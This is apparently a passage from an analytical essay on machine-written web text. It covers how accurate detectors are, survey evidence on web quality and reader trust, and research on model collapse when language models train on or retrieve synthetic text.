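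Detectors also disagree about individual pages more than their reported accuracy suggests. The Pew Research Center's two detectors gave the same verdict on 96% of pages, but they agreed mostly on pages that were obviously human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two detectors flagged similar numbers of pages as machine-written, they agreed on only about half of the pages that at least one flagged.

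If a developer ran Open Pangram on 1,000 English pages, 328 of which contained machine text, it would catch 236 of those and miss 92, at the error rates given earlier. It would also throw out 30 human pages. The machine share of the collection would fall from 33% to about 13%, which is useful for a developer who can accept losing some human pages. But about one in nine of the flagged pages would be human, which is far too many to justify accusing anyone based on a flag.

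In October 2026, days after awarding the Caine Prize for African Writing, the organizers placed the winning story under review because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report no conclusive finding. Kirschenbaum's distrust of detectors is reasonable in cases like this one, and especially for students who write non-standard English, since none of these tests measured accuracy on their writing separately. But his distrust goes too far if it means that nobody can filter machine text in bulk.

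In an interview with the University of Maryland College of Arts and Humanities, Kirschenbaum called the closure of wordfreq, a word-counting project, "an alarm bell". Bulk filtering would not have saved the project, because its creator, Robyn Speer, gave a moral reason for closing it as well as the doubt about who had written its samples. Speer wrote that text-collecting tools now mostly serve to train generative AI, and that she did not want to do anything that could benefit it.

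Even a modest share of machine text distorts word counts, because models overuse certain words. Bestvater and colleagues found that on English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, a group of words including "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry" rose from 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in 2026. Em dashes roughly doubled. A detector could remove many of the machine-written pages, but because it relies partly on vocabulary, it would distort the word frequencies that wordfreq was built to measure.

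### Has the web become blander or less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about machine text. They asked 853 American adults whether they agreed with each belief, then looked for evidence in 33 monthly samples of new websites between August 2022 and May 2025. For each belief, they chose a measure and checked whether it rose or fell with the month's share of machine text. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two moved in perfect step, and 0 that they were unrelated. The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relation, and the researchers accepted results with *p*-values below 0.05.

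| Belief | Agreed | Monthly measure | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Falsehoods are more frequent | 75.1% | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles link to fewer sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
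| Texts are longer but emptier | 60.7% | How far a file shrinks when compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles are vanishing | 83.0% | Shared three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Testing supported only the beliefs about narrower meaning and a cheerful tone. It did not support the most popular belief, that everyone is starting to sound the same, or the belief about falsehoods.

These tests are too weak to show that machine text has left accuracy and style unchanged. With 33 data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and a real correlation of 0.3 would be missed about six times in ten. The test for falsehoods is weaker still. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, with some overlap, which comes to six or seven different articles a month. With so few articles, the monthly error rate will vary a lot by chance, whatever is happening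 on the web. The measure of style is also crude, because two writers with very different voices still share most of their three-letter sequences.

The positive results, by contrast, may not reflect an effect of machine text. Its share rose over almost the whole period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose steadily. A better test would be whether cheerfulness jumped unusually in the same months as machine text.

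Dolezal and colleagues also compared machine pages directly with other pages, which gives evidence that depends less on the trend. Machine pages scored about twice as high for positive tone (0.70 against 0.34). They were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning, although both scores were very low (0.070 against 0.053, where 1 means identical). I find the result on tone fairly convincing as a description of machine pages, but it doesn't show that the models caused the tone. Companies use models heavily for marketing copy, which was already upbeat when people wrote it. Comparing human and machine pages of the same type would help to separate the effect of the model from that of the type of page.

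### Do readers stop trusting what they read?

Three-quarters of the Americans in that survey thought they were seeing more false information as AI content spread, but the fact-check found no clear increase. People who rarely used AI were more likely than regular users to believe negative claims about machine text. Kirschenbaum's claim about trust therefore needs separate evidence.

The best experiment so far is about images. Campante and colleagues showed a randomly chosen group of readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a major German newspaper, how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readers' answers vary), and trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1. Yet daily visits to the paper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later,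 subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, or about a third fewer readers leaving.

These readers relied more on a source they already knew, whereas Kirschenbaum expected readers to stop believing anything online. The researchers' explanation is that a trustworthy source becomes more valuable as misinformation spreads. This helps established newspapers but may hurt honest, unknown websites, which have no reputation to reassure wary readers.

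The experiment tested a single warning, given to people who already read a respected newspaper, so it provides little evidence about the effects of reading machine-written filler for years. Researchers from the same universities and newspaper ran another trial in September 2025, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), but it also concerned deepfakes. A direct test of Kirschenbaum's claim would vary how much machine text people read over several months, then survey them on which sources they still believe.

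## Whether models decline when they train on machine text

Kirschenbaum's claim that machine text will feed back into new models is the easiest of his four to accept. Developers train on the public web, where Visokay and colleagues found machine text on nearly a quarter of pages. His essay did not address whether this harms the models. In May 2023, two months after the essay, a team led by Ilia Shumailov released a preprint on what they called model collapse, and *Nature* published a version the following year. The essay and the preprint are easy to read as one warning, because the preprint describes a harm from the feedback loop in Kirschenbaum's essay.

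*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. At first the models lose information about rare cases. Later they settle on output that bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

### How rare things disappear

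Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, explain the mechanism with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times. The chance that a given face, say the 2, never comes up is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The chance that at least one of the six faces is missing is about 73%. They then reweight the die to match those ten rolls. If no 2 came up, its probability is now zero, so a 2 can never come up again. If they keep rolling and reweighting, the die loses more faces in the same way until eventually only one is left.

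How quickly variety shrinks depends on the number of rolls in each round. Two rolls of a fair die differ 83% of the time. With ten rolls a round, that figure falls by a tenth each round on average, to 29% after ten rounds. With 1,000 rolls a round, it is still above 82% after ten rounds.

A language model can produce an enormous number of phrases, most of them rare. A one-in-a-million phrase will be missing from a random sample of a million phrases about 37% of the time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved for a simple model that the time before a word disappears from its output is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

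Shumailov and colleagues call this sampling problem statistical approximation error and consider it the main source of collapse. A second source, functional expressivity error, arises when a model is too simple for the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate humps puts much of the probability in the gap between them, where there are few real examples. A third, functional approximation error, comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

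### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty −log *p*, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely pieces. Training on a set of Wikipedia articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34.

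The researchers then cut the articles into blocks of 64 pieces and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on this artificial collection, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, the models got worse by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. The first seems more likely, because Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read the preprint's graph as showing perplexity levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When the researchers mixed in a random tenth of the original data each time, the models got only slightly worse.

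The decline was easier to see in the text itself. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Discouraging the models from repeating themselves made them worse, doubling the perplexity.

The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a language model, but its design exaggerates it. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and therefore drops rare wording. Chatbots normally pick at random among likely next words, which preserves more variety. The harsher version of the experiment also discarded all the human text after one round.

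### Replacing old text or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that new text on the web is added to the old text rather than replacing it. They seem to be right so far, since about three-quarters of English web pages are probably older than ChatGPT.

Researchers trained a series of small models from scratch on simple children's stories. When they replaced the previous collection with each model's output, error rose every round. When they added the output to everything collected before, error stayed level or fell for every model size they tried. The "real" stories had themselves come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original collection, whether or not people wrote it.

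They also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from *d* inputs. Each round supplies *T* data points with random noise of variance σ². The first model's average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

*E*₁ = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If each round's data replace the old, the error after *n* rounds is *n* × *E*₁, as earlier researchers had shown. If the data accumulate, it is

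*E*₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *E*₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64 × *E*₁. The difference arises because the data added in round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the pool. Their noise moves the model 1/*i* as far, and squaring turns that into 1/*i*².

The last column of the table adds a comparison: the error if people had written all the data in the accumulated pool.

| Rounds | Old data replaced | New data added to old | Same amount, all human |
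|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | about 0.01 |

The third column is good evidence against the fear that models will become useless, but it also shows that adding machine text doesn't improve them. After ten rounds, the pool is ten times as large and the model is slightly worse than it was after the first round.

Rare features can also disappear even when average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a similar test on pictures of faces. Models trained on accumulated data still reproduced the main differences between faces, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

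### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation paper, reviewed 28 papers with colleagues and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit or variety to disappear. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Two teams looked at the same graph of this result and disagreed about whether collapse had occurred or been avoided.

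*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be if it had been trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the accumulating models in the table have collapsed, although Gerstgrasser and colleagues offer them as proof that collapse is avoidable.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long collapse would take. In the die model, the number of rounds before only one face is left grows in proportion to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They calculate that with about a quadrillion pieces of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This fits with Suresh and colleagues' finding that rare words disappear first. A word that occurs only a few times could vanish within a few rounds,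 while common words would last almost indefinitely. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose rare material but say it is unclear how much or how fast.

### The case that small shares do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, make the strongest reply to the optimists. They show that even 1% of synthetic data (machine output used for training) can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In their simplest case, with *n* examples in total, the error is approximately

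σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real pattern. More data shrink the first term but leave the second untouched, so the error can never fall below *p*²*c*².

The 1% result is correct, but the effect is small. At *p* = 0.01, the floor is a ten-thousandth of *c*². If σ² and *c*² both equal 1, the first term stays above the floor until there are 10,000 examples for every input. At 33%, roughly the highest estimate for English pages, the floor rises to 0.11*c*². A filter that lowered the share to 13%, as Open Pangram could, would cut the floor to about 0.017*c*², less than a sixth as high. Regression is far simpler than language, but the calculation suggests that an imperfect filter can remove most of the harm.

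Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories and found that moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the models' improvement. The researchers expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026), a theoretical paper, puts more weight on new human writing. It analyses a simplified language model whose training data in each round contain a fixed share *α* of new human text. If the collection is large and stays the same size, the error settles at about 1/(1 − (1 − *α*)²) times the first model's error, which is 1.3 times when half the text is new human writing and 5.3 times when a tenth is. If the collection grows without limit, the error falls to zero for any fixed share above zero, even if nobody sorts human text from machine text. If it grows without new human text, later models never improve on the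 first.

This is more hopeful than the floor in *Strong Model Collapse*, largely because Bakshi and Chakraborty assume that synthetic text gets better as the models that write it improve, while Dohmatob and colleagues' main result holds its quality fixed. Each assumption probably fits part of the web, since old machine text stays online beside the output of newer models.

Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. They write that collapse can appear within a few generations and that researchers generally consider it irreversible, for which they cite Shumailov's preprint. Collapse is irreversible for the die, but a developer with an old copy of the web can train a new model on it. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading labs already have such copies, though these contain nothing about events, slang or discoveries since 2022.

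### What developers do

According to *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026), developers deal with machine text in training data through data cleaning, watermarks (hidden statistical marks in a model's output), policies on synthetic data and, in some cases, "blissful ignorance". The paper's theorems concern an imaginary opponent who puts a model's earlier output back into its training examples. The model can sometimes learn to discount that output, but for some sets of possible languages the contamination makes success impossible.

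Developers also generate training text on purpose. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a method for training a language model on synthetic text alone. Developers can choose the source material and discard bad results, which may reduce the risk of the decline seen in the collapse experiments. If the text is code, they can run it to see whether it works. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, under some conditions, this kind of checking turns short-term decline into improvement in a regression model.

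The type of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares web text rephrased by a model with textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch. Most of the benefits came from the rephrased text. The textbook-style text often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. If the same holds for pages that developers collect by accident, a person's article polished by a model should do less damage than a content farm's output. Kirschenbaum's soft version of the textpocalypse would then harm future models less than the hard version.

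By one measure, OpenAI's models have been improving faster than before. OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). This loss is the average penalty on unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

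That makes a severe decline at OpenAI so far unlikely. Machine text may still have done damage that better methods outweighed. Performance on code is also weak evidence of how well a model writes prose.

A model's average loss can also fall while its loss on rare material rises. Suppose 99% of a text is common material with a loss of 2.0 and 1% is rare material with a loss of 6.0, for an average of 2.04. If the loss on the common material falls to 1.9 and the loss on the rare material rises to 7.0, the average still falls to 1.95.

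*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, synthetic data could strengthen skills that an instruction-following model already had and weaken those it had barely learned.

### From model collapse to knowledge collapse

Some researchers worry about a similar narrowing in what people know. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) describes knowledge collapse as a decline towards a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas. This would be one form of the epistemic erosion that Heckman feared. Dolezal and colleagues found that new websites have become more alike in meaning, which fits this worry, though the trend has other possible causes.

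Hodel and West tested whether a variety of models slows the decline. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round of training, they pooled the copies' output, shuffled it and divided it again for the next round. The single model did best for the first two or three rounds and then deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly, because each had so little text to train on, but improved. Four models had the best average over ten rounds, and the number of models that performed best increased with more rounds. When they used a larger model with the same amount of text, that number rose from four to sixteen.

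This is decent evidence that models can correct one another's errors, but weaker evidence about ideas. Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, not the range of views they could express. Most of their tests also replaced the old data each round, the condition that makes collapse most likely. When they put back a tenth of the original text, the advantage of having several models shrank but did not disappear.

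Machine text can also narrow a chatbot's answers without any new training. Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Druck and Smith, who work at Graphite, simulated what happens when those pages include articles based on the chatbot's own earlier answers. They put 1,019 questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, they collected ten answers to a question, turned one or more into online articles and added those to the sources available for the next round.

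Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. For questions that ask for a list, such as the best streamers on the video site Twitch, this meant that all ten answers named the same people or things, and for questions that ask for advice, that the ten answers paraphrased one another. Some questions had already collapsed at the start (2% to 7% of the list questions and 7% to 32% of the advice questions), so the overall figure somewhat overstates the change. In the Twitch example, some streamers appeared in only a few of the first ten answers, but by the fifth round every streamer appeared in all ten or in none.

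A single article was often enough to start the process, because the models favoured articles based on their own answers. They cited these 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other machine-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. Among pages that scored full marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the gap was still 38.2% to 13.3%.

Filtering the training data would not prevent this, since the model finds the pages after training. But the simulations leave out much of the real web. Nobody publishes new human pages during the rounds, and every added article answers exactly the question the model will be asked again. Druck and Smith do not claim to have shown that such a collapse is already happening, but they found that in June 2026 a detector classed 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions as wholly or partly machine-written.

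They also describe how a model's choices can enter training data without any detector catching them. A writer asks a chatbot for the best films of all time, then writes an article based on its list in their own words. Training the next chatbot on that article reinforces the same choices. Nobody knows how common such articles are, because every estimate of machine text on the web relies on detectors that respond to wording.
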